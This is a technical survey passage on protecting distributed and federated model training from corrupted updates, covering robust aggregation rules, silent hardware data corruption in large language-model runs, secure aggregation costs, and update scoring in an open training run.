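The theory behind DETOX requires random groups and, for groups of five or more, fewer than one Byzantine worker in 40. An attacker who can choose which machines to corrupt could put two in the same group and win its vote. With five corrupted machines, the attacker could win two of the 15 votes, or 13%, which is a larger share than they would control without groups.

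ByzShield, by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, makes this harder by spreading the copies so that any two workers have at most one portion of the batch in common. With 15 workers, it divides the batch into 25 portions and gives each worker five, so three workers compute each portion. Two attackers can corrupt at most one portion. The table gives the largest share of gradients that attackers can corrupt if they choose their machines well.

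| Corrupted workers out of 15 | No redundancy | Groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

With six corrupted workers, ByzShield no longer does better than methods without redundancy. It is also slow, because each worker sends a separate gradient for every portion of data it processes. In a test with 25 workers on CPUs, a full training run took 10.81 hours with ByzShield, 4 hours with DETOX and 3.14 hours with a plain median.

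Draco, DETOX and ByzShield need workers to share data, because a vote works only if honest workers send the same gradient. Two honest hospitals with different patients would send different gradients. If the workers' chips round differently, the server would also have to count nearly equal gradients as matching. Workers can share data in a data centre whose operator owns the whole dataset, but the requirement rules out using these methods in most federated learning.

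### Voting on signs

A worker can also send only the sign of each gradient value, which takes one bit. For every parameter, the server counts the positive and negative votes and moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the direction the majority favours. An attacker can't gain influence by sending a huge number, because each worker has one vote per parameter.

For 8 billion parameters, the gradient signs take up 1 GB instead of 16 GB. If 64 machines each count the votes for one slice of the parameters, each receives about 2 GB per step, compared with 31.5 GB for an ordinary all-reduce. This would save little time in a data centre where the all-reduce already overlaps with computation, but much more over slow connections.

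The majority sign can differ from the sign of the average. If nine workers compute a gradient of −0.1 for some parameter and one computes 2, the average is 0.11, but the vote is nine to one for a negative sign, so the parameter moves the wrong way. According to Gupta and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues' convergence proof for sign voting requires honest gradients to follow identical distributions with a single peak. Heterogeneous data violate this condition. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy explain that symmetry is plausible when workers share a distribution, because each gradient averages many examples and such averages tend towards a symmetric bell curve. Small mini-batches and rare features weaken that argument, as they do for the median.

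Sign voting is also weak when honest workers are evenly split. Rajput and colleagues tested it with 45 workers, five of which always voted negative on every parameter. ResNet-18 reached only 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a larger image model reached 2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Combining sign voting with DETOX raised these figures to 79% and 40%.

Five votes out of 45 can do this much harm because many gradient values are mostly noise. If 40 honest workers vote at random on a parameter, the majority matches the five attackers' vote about 79% of the time. The attackers push these parameters in the same direction at every step, so the errors add up. The proof by Bernstein and colleagues covers a weaker attacker that can multiply its own gradient by some factor but can't see other workers' gradients.

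### A cheaper way to improve a simple rule

Dahan and Levy's method, which averages the updates closest to a robust reference point, needs far less computation than nearest-neighbour mixing. The server measures each update's distance to one reference point instead of to every other update. With 64 workers, this takes about 192 operations per parameter, compared with 6,048 for all the pairwise distances. Apart from computing the reference point, the method takes on the order of nd + n log n operations for n workers and d parameters, almost the same as averaging.

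If the reference rule has robustness factor κ and a fraction δ of the workers is corrupted, the new factor is at most 16δ(1 + κ). With one corrupted worker out of 100, this lowers the median's guaranteed factor from 4.1 to about 0.8. With ten corrupted, the guarantee gets worse, rising from 5.1 to 9.8. The proved benefit therefore applies only when about 5% of workers or fewer are corrupted. The method may still help beyond that, because the factor of 16 comes from a proof that uses several loose estimates.

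In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method often matched or beat nearest-neighbour mixing against reversed gradients and false labels. It did worse against strong versions of attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates, because corrupted updates near the reference point remain in the average. Applying nearest-neighbour mixing first sometimes improved the results further, but it requires computing pairwise distances again. The method also doesn't reduce network traffic, the main source of Garfield's overhead.

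### Smaller messages and fewer rounds

Workers can reduce traffic by sending only part of each gradient, but if each worker picks its own part at random, honest workers look different from one another. Suppose two honest workers both compute the gradient (1, 1), and each sends one randomly chosen value, doubled to make up for the missing one. The server might receive (2, 0) from one and (0, 2) from the other. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by having every worker send values for the same randomly chosen parameters. The server then keeps a running average for each worker, which smooths out the effect of the missing values. It applies a robust rule to those averages.

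The newer method needed fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy than Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method that also combines compression with a robust rule. It needed 2.3 times fewer on CIFAR-10 when workers sent half of each gradient, and over 4.5 times fewer on MNIST when they sent a tenth. The largest model tested had about 11 million parameters.

Their proof does not guarantee less communication than uncompressed training. If workers send a tenth of each gradient, the bound allows for ten times as many rounds, which would leave the total upload unchanged. The server still sends out the whole model every round, so the total download could grow tenfold. In some of the tests, the smaller messages did make up for the extra rounds. The server also needs a lot of memory. For 64 workers and 8 billion parameters, the running averages alone would take about 2 terabytes at four bytes per value.

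Contacting only some of the workers each round, as is common in federated learning, also saves traffic, but a small sample may contain mostly Byzantine workers. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and a 10% chance of contacting each worker, Byzantine workers outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. No rule that uses only the current round's messages can handle those rounds.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* solves this by storing the latest running average from every worker. The server gradually shrinks the averages of workers it hasn't contacted and includes them when it applies the robust rule. The rule always receives 25 inputs, of which only five are corrupted. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method stayed stable in most tests, while robust versions of two standard federated methods collapsed during the first pass through the data. However, it did poorly with some aggregation rules.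 Its proof suggests that contacting a tenth of the workers may require about ten times as many rounds.

Accelerated methods use information from earlier steps to converge in fewer rounds than ordinary gradient descent. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) treats the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a limited error, so that existing theory about optimisation with inaccurate gradients applies. The number of rounds its accelerated method needs grows with the square root of the condition number (the ratio between the loss's steepest and gentlest curvature), rather than with the condition number itself, as in ordinary gradient descent. If the condition number is 100, this is roughly a tenfold reduction.

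The accelerated method tolerates fewer corrupted workers in return. With a condition number of 100, the worst-case limit falls from on the order of one worker in 100 to one in 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The theory also requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Gaucher and colleagues also analyse a case where the server has its own loss function that resembles the workers' average loss. The server can then compute more between rounds and contact the workers less often. The closer the resemblance, the fewer rounds the server needs.

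### Letting the network lose packets

A system that tolerates incorrect gradients can keep training without waiting for the network to resend lost packets. Damaskinos and colleagues tested this with 19 workers, sending the gradients from eight of them over UDP and setting f to 8. When packets were lost, AggregaThor filled the gaps with arbitrary values and used Multi-Krum to handle the damaged gradients. With 10% of packets dropped, it reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow, which used a reliable protocol.

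The comparison made TensorFlow look especially slow. TCP sharply reduces its sending rate when it detects lost packets, and both systems took about ten times as long as without the artificial drops. The eight unreliable connections also accounted for all the faults Multi-Krum could tolerate, so a single Byzantine worker on another connection would have exceeded its limit.

The speedup came from not resending lost packets, and that can speed up averaging too. Damaskinos and colleagues also built a version of averaging that marks missing values and leaves them out. It did about as well as AggregaThor when they added no packet loss, but they didn't report testing it at 10% loss. Unlike AggregaThor, that version needs numbered packets.

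*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* develops the averaging approach for large models. Each machine is responsible for one slice of the parameters and averages whichever gradients arrive for it. If packets are lost at random, the average is still an unbiased, though slightly noisier, estimate of the true gradient. The machine then sends its updated slice to the others, and any machine that doesn't receive it keeps its old values until a later update arrives.

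The machines' models can therefore differ, but the differences don't keep growing. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, the expected squared difference between two copies of a parameter settles at about 0.18 times the mean squared size of one update. The proof assumes that messages are lost independently, but real networks often lose many packets at once.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 7B for 5,000 steps on 64 chips. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

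| Share of slices lost | Perplexity on held-out text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.65 | – |
| 10% | 10.78 | +1.2% |
| 20% | 10.93 | +2.6% |
| 40% | 11.36 | +6.7% |

According to the paper's summary, 10% loss changes perplexity by at most 0.8%, but that figure matches the increase on the training data, which was 0.77%. The experiments simulated the losses on a reliable network, so they measured the effect on accuracy and not the time saved. They also replaced each lost gradient slice with the one from the previous step, whereas the proof uses a different method.

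This was the only one of these tests to use a model with billions of parameters. The measured speedups for DETOX, compressed training and AggregaThor all come from small image models. The large-model system also doesn't protect against Byzantine workers. It can leave out a gradient that never arrives, but it still averages in a corrupted gradient that arrives in full.

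## How do large data-centre runs handle corrupted updates?

Operators of the largest training runs keep the plain average and try to find the machine that is corrupting it. They limit the length of the combined gradient, watch for sudden changes, repeat suspicious steps, replace faulty machines, and return to a saved copy of the model if necessary. These measures add little to the training time and work well against large faults. They miss many small ones, but a small error from one worker does little damage when averaged with thousands of correct gradients.

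### From one chip to every copy of the model

A GPU can get a multiplication wrong during the backward pass without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. The error spreads to the gradients that depend on that result, and the all-reduce then averages it into the gradients that every worker receives.

All copies of the model then take the same wrong step and stay identical. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that comparing the copies doesn't reveal this kind of corruption. If a chip goes wrong later, while applying the update, the comparison shows it because its copy no longer matches the others.

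### How often it happens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that silent corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54-day run, or 1.4%. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems of all kinds caused about 78%.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system repeated about 0.25% of training steps because some measurement looked suspicious, and that 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700.

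ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). NaN values accounted for 148 of the incidents, or 0.3%. Bad data and software bugs can also produce NaN values, and probably caused some of these.

Meta (2025) estimates about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. At the higher rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones. The counts from training runs include only corruption that somebody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

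### Effects on language models

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports results from 15 defective machines. On the worst one, the error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the true gradient's length. During pre-training, the loss looked nearly the same as on a healthy machine, but the model's weights drifted away from the correct ones.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model usually gave normal accuracy too. But on one defective machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero on a reading-comprehension test.

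In these tests, the defective machine did all the computing. In a run with 1,000 workers, the same 5.1% error from one worker would change the average by only about 0.005%.

The damage from corrupted updates also depends on the learning rate. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained language models on 12 defective machines at Amazon. At a low learning rate, the worst final loss was only 0.17% above a healthy machine's. When the rate was ten times higher, five machines did clearly worse and one diverged. The healthy machine got its best result at that higher rate, so the rate an engineer would choose on healthy hardware was also the most vulnerable to corruption.

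The same high rate caused little trouble when they started from a checkpoint that a healthy machine had produced after 2,000 steps, so corruption was evidently more dangerous early in training.

### Skipping steps and clipping the gradient

The simplest protection is to check whether the combined gradient contains NaN or infinity and skip the update if it does. PyTorch's gradient scaler does this automatically for models trained in the float16 number format. Large language models mostly use bfloat16, which doesn't need the scaler, so their developers have to add the check themselves.

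Skipping steps works for an isolated fault but not for a machine that keeps failing. When Pei and colleagues trained a larger model, one defective machine produced NaN values. They skipped the affected steps, but training still diverged after about 1,500 steps because the machine also produced huge finite gradients.

Gradient clipping deals with huge finite values. If the combined gradient g is longer than a threshold τ, often 1, the program shortens it:

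g → τ · g/‖g‖

Altenbernd and colleagues found that, without clipping, a single corrupted gradient made AdamW's running average of squared gradients infinite. AdamW divides each step by the square root of that average, so the steps became zero and training stalled. With clipping, the loss jumped repeatedly but training continued.

Clipping can cause trouble when the gradient's computed length isn't a finite number. If squaring a huge value overflows, the length is infinite, and the formula multiplies the whole gradient by zero. This discards every worker's contribution to that step, so AdamW moves the model using only its record of earlier gradients. If one value is NaN, the length is also NaN, and clipping spreads the NaN to every parameter. PyTorch's clipping function has an option to raise an error in both cases, but it is off by default.

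### Clipping before or after averaging

Clipping after averaging limits the length of a step but not its direction. Suppose 1,000 workers train a model with two parameters, and 999 of them send the gradient (1, 0) while one faulty worker sends (0, 1,000,000). The average is (0.999, 1,000), and clipping shortens it but leaves it pointing almost exactly in the faulty worker's direction.

| Method | Combined gradient |
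|---|---|
| Average only | (0.999, 1,000) |
| Average, then clip to length 1 | (0.001, 1) |
| Clip each worker's gradient to length 1, then average | (0.999, 0.001) |

When gradients are averaged before clipping, as is usual, the step has a normal length but points in almost the same direction as the faulty worker's gradient, and the honest gradients contribute almost nothing. If each of the n workers clips its own gradient to norm τ before averaging, one corrupted gradient can contribute at most τ/n to the average. This is similar to one pass of centered clipping that starts from zero.

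AdamW changes the effect somewhat because it rescales each parameter's update separately. If one value is far larger than all earlier gradients for a parameter, its size cancels out of the formula, and the parameter moves by (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate. Here β₁ and β₂ control how quickly AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square decay. With β₁ = 0.9, the parameter moves by 0.45 times the learning rate if β₂ is 0.95, but 3.2 times if β₂ is 0.999. This may partly explain why Pei and colleagues found more damage with the higher β₂, where the worst loss was 3.08% above the healthy machine's. They attribute the damage to less stable training.

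Clipping before averaging needs no extra traffic and little arithmetic, but it has three drawbacks:

- **Timing:** A worker doesn't know the length of its gradient until the backward pass ends, so PyTorch can't send the first buckets early. In the earlier example of 64 GPUs training a model with 8 billion parameters, losing all of that overlap would add about 0.07 seconds to a 2-second step, or 3.5%.
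- **Threshold:** One worker's gradient is noisier than the average, and therefore usually longer. A threshold that suits the average would clip honest workers too.
- **Equivalence:** The result no longer matches training on one machine with the whole batch.

It also relies on the faulty chip to clip correctly. Each worker would need a separate check for gradients that aren't finite, so that it could send zeros instead and preserve the other workers' contributions.

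Pei and colleagues tried limiting each gradient value separately. A fixed limit strict enough to prevent divergence raised the healthy machine's loss from 2.613 to 2.671. A limit based on each parameter's recent gradients also prevented divergence but raised that loss less, to 2.629 at the strictest setting. Neither kind of limit stopped the NaN values in the larger model.

### Watching for loss spikes

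Monitoring software can raise an alarm when the loss or the length of the gradient jumps. ByteDance's system, for example, treats a fivefold increase as a sign of a fault. Engineers may respond by skipping the data from just before the jump, changing the training settings or checking the hardware.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how confusing these jumps in the loss can be. ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs, but not in the next two, then jumped again in several later runs at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

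In that study, watching the loss and gradient length would have caught only 25% of 40 defective GPUs. When the researchers inserted artificial faults, the same checks caught about 16% of them, after more than 100 steps on average, by which time the corruption had affected many updates.

### Testing and replacing machines

Operators also test machines directly by running calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. A second tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

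A GPU can pass such tests and still fail in training, because many defects appear only with particular operations and input values. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests caught between 20% and 37.5% of the 40 defective GPUs. Wan and colleagues report that one NVIDIA diagnostic catches 70%, but they probably tested it on a different set of faults.

One round of testing before deployment isn't enough either. It found only a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed cases, while 40% appeared after about a year of use.

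Chip designers have started to build checks into the hardware. Google's Ironwood chip can check its arithmetic while a program is running, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025*.

### Replaying suspicious steps

The most direct check is to repeat the same calculation and compare the results. This works only if healthy machines produce exactly the same bits, so engineers must fix the random numbers, the GPU operations and the order in which the all-reduce adds gradients. ByteDance always trains with these fixed, and Zheng and colleagues found that doing so changed step time by less than 0.01%.

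While training Gemini 2.5, Google repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums, short codes calculated from intermediate results, for each chip. This usually identified failing chips within a few minutes, whereas the search could take many hours on earlier large runs. Although 94% of the replays were false alarms, they amounted to less than 0.25% of all steps.

ByteDance's SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues describe, works in two stages:

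1. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares checksums of the results passed between groups of layers. This identifies a suspicious group of machines.
2. Training resumes on the other machines. Meanwhile, the system compares the suspicious group with a healthy one in more detail to find the defective GPU.

The first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and the checksums add less than 4% to the replay time. Training can resume within an hour. SDCHunter caught all 40 defective GPUs in the comparison, but ByteDance had already confirmed that these were defective, so there may be others that nobody has found. SDCHunter also caught 91% of the artificial faults.

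Rare faults are harder to find by replay. Some of the GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an earlier replay method would need 29% as much computing as the whole training run to find a GPU that visibly affects the loss in one replay out of 1,000.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a trigger for replay that takes less computation. Their detector repeats the latest step when the size of AdamW's updates changes suddenly. It added about 1% to the running time and restored the loss to its fault-free level in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But they switched the faults off during each repeat, and if a chip made the same mistake every time, another machine would have to check its work.

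All these methods need something to trigger the replay. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* proposes an extra worker that repeats one worker's calculation at each step, switching to a different worker each time. With 64 workers, this would use about 1.6% more hardware and check each worker once every 64 steps. Meta lists a similar method among its own measures but says it requires significant changes to the training program.

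*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the most vulnerable calculations continuously. It recomputes part of the attention mechanism, which determines how a model relates words to one another, and rescales gradients to make bit flips less harmful. This added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time of two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

### Returning to a checkpoint

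A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state. If a corrupted update has changed the model, engineers can reload a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat the steps since then. But if they notice the fault late, recent checkpoints may contain the damage too.

Checkpoints are also the usual remedy for crashes. PyTorch's launcher, *torchrun*, can restart all the workers when one fails, and the training program then reloads its latest checkpoint. A newer PyTorch project, *torchft*, lets the remaining groups of workers continue without the failed one. Google did something similar when training Gemini 2.5. Training lost only tens of seconds per interruption and ran at about 97% of normal speed while the failed group recovered. Like PyTorch's time limits, these tools don't catch wrong gradients.

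### ByteRobust and its 97%

ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues describe, combines most of these measures. A controller outside the training job receives reports from a program on each machine and tries the quickest remedies first:

1. If a check clearly identifies a faulty machine, the controller replaces it with a spare that is already prepared.
2. If the cause is unclear, it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests.
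3. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary.
4. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code.
5. If that doesn't help, it replays the job on small groups of machines.

If only one machine is faulty and the fault appears in both rounds, the last step needs only two rounds to find it. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, the system puts them in groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second, it groups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the faulty one because it is the only machine in both groups.

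ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, a job using ByteRobust spent up to 97% of the elapsed time on productive training.

Very little of this result concerns corruption. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed the group replay. In the three-month run, the failures without a clear error message were jobs that hung or slowed down. Effective training time doesn't measure whether the results are correct, so a run with a defective GPU would count as productive until somebody noticed the defect.

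However, corruption takes up more time than its frequency suggests. ByteRobust took an average of 4,289 seconds to resolve a NaN incident and 93 seconds to resolve a CUDA error, the most common kind of GPU software or hardware failure. At those rates, the 148 NaN incidents would take about 176 hours to resolve, a third of the time needed for all 19,968 CUDA errors. These totals are rough because the times come from two large jobs and the counts from all jobs.

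### Comparison with a robust rule

| Fault | Usual data-centre measures | Robust rule, such as a median |
|---|---|---|
| One worker sends NaN or infinity | A check catches it, but the step may be lost | Ignores it, if the code handles such values |
| One worker sends a huge finite gradient | Clipping limits the length of the step, and monitoring may trigger a replay | Limits the damage in the same step |
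| One worker's gradient is slightly wrong | Usually miss it unless something triggers a replay | Usually lets it through |
| A chip makes a mistake while applying the update | Comparing copies of the model can catch it | Misses it |
| All workers run the same faulty code | Replay gives the same wrong result | Misses it |

A robust aggregation rule has the clearest advantage when a faulty machine sends huge but finite gradients, because the rule keeps the honest workers' contributions and nobody has to detect the fault first. But it doesn't repair or remove the faulty machine, and operators would still need checkpoints and spare machines for crashes.

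The time lost depends heavily on how often faults occur. At the rate in Llama 3's training, a 54-day run would have six incidents. If each stopped the job for an hour, as with SDCHunter, the run would lose six hours, or 0.5% of its time.

At the upper estimate for the 64-GPU example, a median would make every step 16% longer and add 207 hours to the same run. It would save time only if each incident otherwise delayed the run by more than about 35 hours. If better overlap reduced the median's overhead to 1%, the break-even point would fall to about two hours per incident. ByteDance's engineers spent days on such faults before they had a fast replay system, so a median with 1% overhead might have been worthwhile then.

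This calculation leaves out undetected corruption, which causes no delay but may produce a worse model. A robust rule would help there only if the corrupted gradients differed clearly from the uncorrupted ones.

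## What is used when the participants are not trusted?

Most known systems that accept updates from strangers still average them. Federated systems commonly limit the size of each update before averaging. Open training runs, which use strangers' hardware, either score the updates or control who may join. Several federated-learning libraries include robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum, but developers have to select them.

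### Robust rules in federated-learning libraries

In federated averaging, the standard method, the server sends the model to a group of phones or institutions. Each trains it for several steps on its own data and sends back the changed model, and the server averages the results. González and colleagues note that newer methods such as FedProx and FedYogi also average. The server usually gives more weight to workers with more data, which adds another weakness because it generally has to accept the dataset size each worker reports.

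TensorFlow Federated, Google's library, includes an aggregator that its developers call robust. It still computes a mean, but first replaces any update whose largest value is far above those in recent rounds with zeros. It also clips long updates to a threshold that adapts to the usual length. Both steps run on the worker's own device, so they help against damaged data but not against someone who has altered the software. The library's standard version of federated averaging computes a plain weighted mean, without either step, unless the developer supplies a different aggregator.

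Flower, another open-source library, includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, although its usual strategy is federated averaging. OpenFL, which began at Intel, offers a median and a geometric median alongside its default weighted average.

ByzFL, the research library by González and colleagues, has the widest choice, with ten robust rules and four ways to make updates more alike before applying a rule. It also simulates attacks, which they say the general-purpose libraries were not designed to do. For each rule, ByzFL records the best accuracy that training reaches under each attack, then reports the lowest of these figures. The lowest figure matters because a rule can do well against one attack and badly against another. In one test by González and colleagues, the trimmed mean withstood a version of the small-change attack by Baruch and colleagues but did worse against two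 other attacks.

Companies publish little about the aggregation rules they use in products, but Google has described its approach for its keyboard app, Gboard. Its engineers reported in 2023 that all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word had differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one user. The system does this by clipping each phone's update and adding random noise to the combined result. Clipping is meant to protect privacy, but it also limits how far a single phone can move the average.

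### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal the examples that produced it, even if the data stays on the phone. Secure aggregation therefore hides the individual updates and shows the server only their sum.

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 1, 2 and 6 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts:

- A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70.
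- A sends 1 + 50 + 20 = 71.
- B sends 2 − 50 + 70 = 22.
- C sends 6 − 20 − 70 = −84.

The server adds 71, 22 and −84 and gets 9, the correct sum, because the random numbers cancel. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the masks of phones that disconnect partway through.

The masks also hide corrupted updates. If C lowered its value by 1,000, the server would get −991 and could not tell which phone was responsible. It also could not compute a median or the distances that Krum needs.

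Touat and colleagues describe two earlier systems that compromise by revealing some of the information to the server. BREA reveals the distances between updates, and SHARE reveals the averages of random groups of updates, to which the server applies a robust rule. Both leak something about the workers' data. Grouping also lets one corrupted phone affect its whole group's average. If 5% of phones are corrupted and each group has ten, about 40% of the groups will contain at least one corrupted phone.

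Each phone can also prove cryptographically that its update is within a size limit, without revealing the update. This prevents the largest attacks, and the server still needs only the sum.

### What it costs to have both

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, describe a system that can run Krum or a trimmed mean on encrypted updates. It divides the work between at least two servers, and the updates stay private as long as one of them is honest. The main steps are:

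1. The servers jointly create a secret random number that none of them knows, and publish it in encrypted form.
2. Each worker splits its update into parts, multiplies them by the encrypted number and sends one part to each server. The results are encrypted too, in a way that allows the servers to calculate with values they can't read.
3. The servers compute the differences or distances between these scaled updates.
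4. They decrypt the results together. Scaling preserves the order, so they can sort or select without learning the original values.
5. Each server checks the others' calculations and stops the process if it finds an error.

A worker that colluded with a server could work out the secret multiplier by comparing its own update with the scaled version. The system therefore also adds random amounts too small to change the order.

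The table gives the traffic in gigabytes for two servers and a model with only 100,000 parameters. The FLTrust rule gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as an update the server computes from a small, clean dataset.

| Rule | 10 workers | 50 workers | 100 workers | 200 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.110 | 3.220 | 13.030 | 26.180 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.061 | 0.824 | 2.257 | 5.924 |
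| FLTrust | 0.026 | 0.132 | 0.263 | 0.527 |
| Check on the update's length | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With 50 workers, Krum needs 644 times as much traffic as the length check. That ratio probably overstates the difference in total traffic, because the length check's 0.005 GB evidently excludes the encrypted updates. In a separate test of a similar check, each of 50 workers uploaded 9.8 MB, or 490 MB in total. If the Krum figure also excludes uploads, adding 490 MB to both would make Krum's total about 7.5 times the length check's. Without encryption, all 50 updates would total only 20 MB at four bytes per value.

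Krum's traffic quadruples between 50 and 100 workers, as expected when the number of worker pairs quadruples. The traffic only doubles between 100 and 200 workers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Size checks are much faster. For a model with 818,000 parameters, PRoVeFL took about 1 second, while two earlier systems that enforce limits on update size, ELSA and RoFL, took 18 and 4,742 seconds. But the largest model tested was very small by current standards. If traffic grew in proportion to parameter count, running Krum this way with 50 workers and 8 billion parameters would transfer about 258 terabytes per round.

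Touat and colleagues designed Giskard to find a median from repeated yes-or-no counts without relying on servers. For each count, a worker splits its answer into secret shares and sends them to a small committee of other workers. The committee verifies that the answer b is 0 or 1 by checking that b × (1 − b) is zero, without learning which it is. A corrupted worker can therefore change each count by at most one. The committees pass their totals up a tree, and the top committee adds random noise for privacy and publishes the result.

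Giskard tolerates corruption in just under a quarter of the workers, because more than three quarters of each committee must be honest. It spreads the work across committees, so with a million workers, 1% of them corrupted, the busiest worker would handle 722 times less traffic than in a design with one committee.

The remaining traffic is still enormous. Touat and colleagues calculate that with 10% of workers corrupted, the busiest worker would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. These figures cover ten rounds of the search for the median of a single number, and they come from counting the values the protocol exchanges, not from running it at that scale. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so with a 100,000-parameter model the busiest worker would exchange about 39 million GB per step, even in the smaller network. Giskard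 scales well as workers join, but this much traffic makes it far from usable for training a neural network.

Giskard's method of adding noise may be more useful. If each worker adds noise to its own update, honest updates vary more and are harder to tell from corrupted ones. Giskard instead adds the noise after combining the answers. In a simulation with 11,850 workers, 24% of them Byzantine, the model reached 63.1% accuracy under a strong attack with a fairly weak privacy setting. With noise on each update and an ordinary median, the model reached 10% accuracy.

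### How many phones can an attacker control?

These tests assume that attackers control a large share of the workers. Kasyap and colleagues tried 10% to 40%, and Touat and colleagues used about 25%.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that such shares are unrealistic for large federated systems. If an app runs on a billion phones, controlling even 0.1% of them means taking over a million. They focused on attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, and tested them on three datasets under conditions closer to those of real products. Simple defences that need little computation, such as limiting the length of each update, kept the models accurate.

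The arithmetic supports this argument if every update has a length limit. Suppose the server selects 1,000 phones per round and 0.1% of all phones are corrupted. On average, each round includes one corrupted phone, which can contribute at most a thousandth of the maximum length to the average. About 63% of rounds would include at least one corrupted phone, and without a limit, a single one could control the result. The argument therefore favours a defence that needs little computation over one that needs a lot, but it doesn't justify having no defence.

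The first of three main objections is that an attacker may not need to take over real phones. Cao and Gong showed in *MPAF* (2022) that an attacker who adds fake devices can greatly reduce accuracy, even when the server clips updates or uses a classical robust rule. How difficult the attack is then depends on how easily someone can register a fake device. Google's engineers wrote in 2019 that their system uses Android's attestation feature, which helps to confirm that a request comes from a genuine phone and app. Such checks can also protect plain averaging by keeping the number of attackers small.

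Backdoors are another concern, because they can leave overall accuracy unchanged. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues planted backdoors that work only on rare inputs. These got past clipping, Krum and a version of the geometric median, so switching from clipping to a defence that needs more computation would not necessarily have helped.

The argument depends on having a huge number of workers. If ten hospitals train a model together, one corrupted hospital is 10% of the workers. The hospitals know one another and can sign contracts, which makes deliberate sabotage less likely, but contracts don't prevent mislabelled data or software bugs. The computation for a robust rule may be manageable with only ten workers, but because their data differ, the rule is more likely to discard honest updates.

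### Scoring updates in Covenant-72B

Open training of language models raises a different problem, because the workers are few and each contributes a large share of the computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval, although the organisers expected each worker to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. At least 70 workers took part over the whole run. An average of 24.4 workers sent updates each round, and the system used an average of 16.9 of those updates.

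Each worker trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then compressed the change in its model by a factor of more than 146 and sent it. Communication and the other work between rounds took about 70 seconds.

A program called a validator chose which updates to use, through a scoring system named Gauntlet:

1. It ran quick checks on every update, for instance to confirm that the worker had an up-to-date model.
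2. For some of the workers, it measured the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying the update. A useful update lowers the loss.
3. It compared the improvement on text assigned to that worker with the improvement on other text. A worker whose update helped more on the other text received a negative score, since it might have copied someone else's work.
4. It combined the results with the worker's past record, and selected up to 20 of the highest-scoring updates.

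The system then rescaled the selected updates relative to their median length and averaged them. This kept an unusually long update from dominating, but each of 17 workers still supplied about 6% of the average. The run also gave workers a financial reason to do the work properly by rewarding useful contributions through the Bittensor blockchain.

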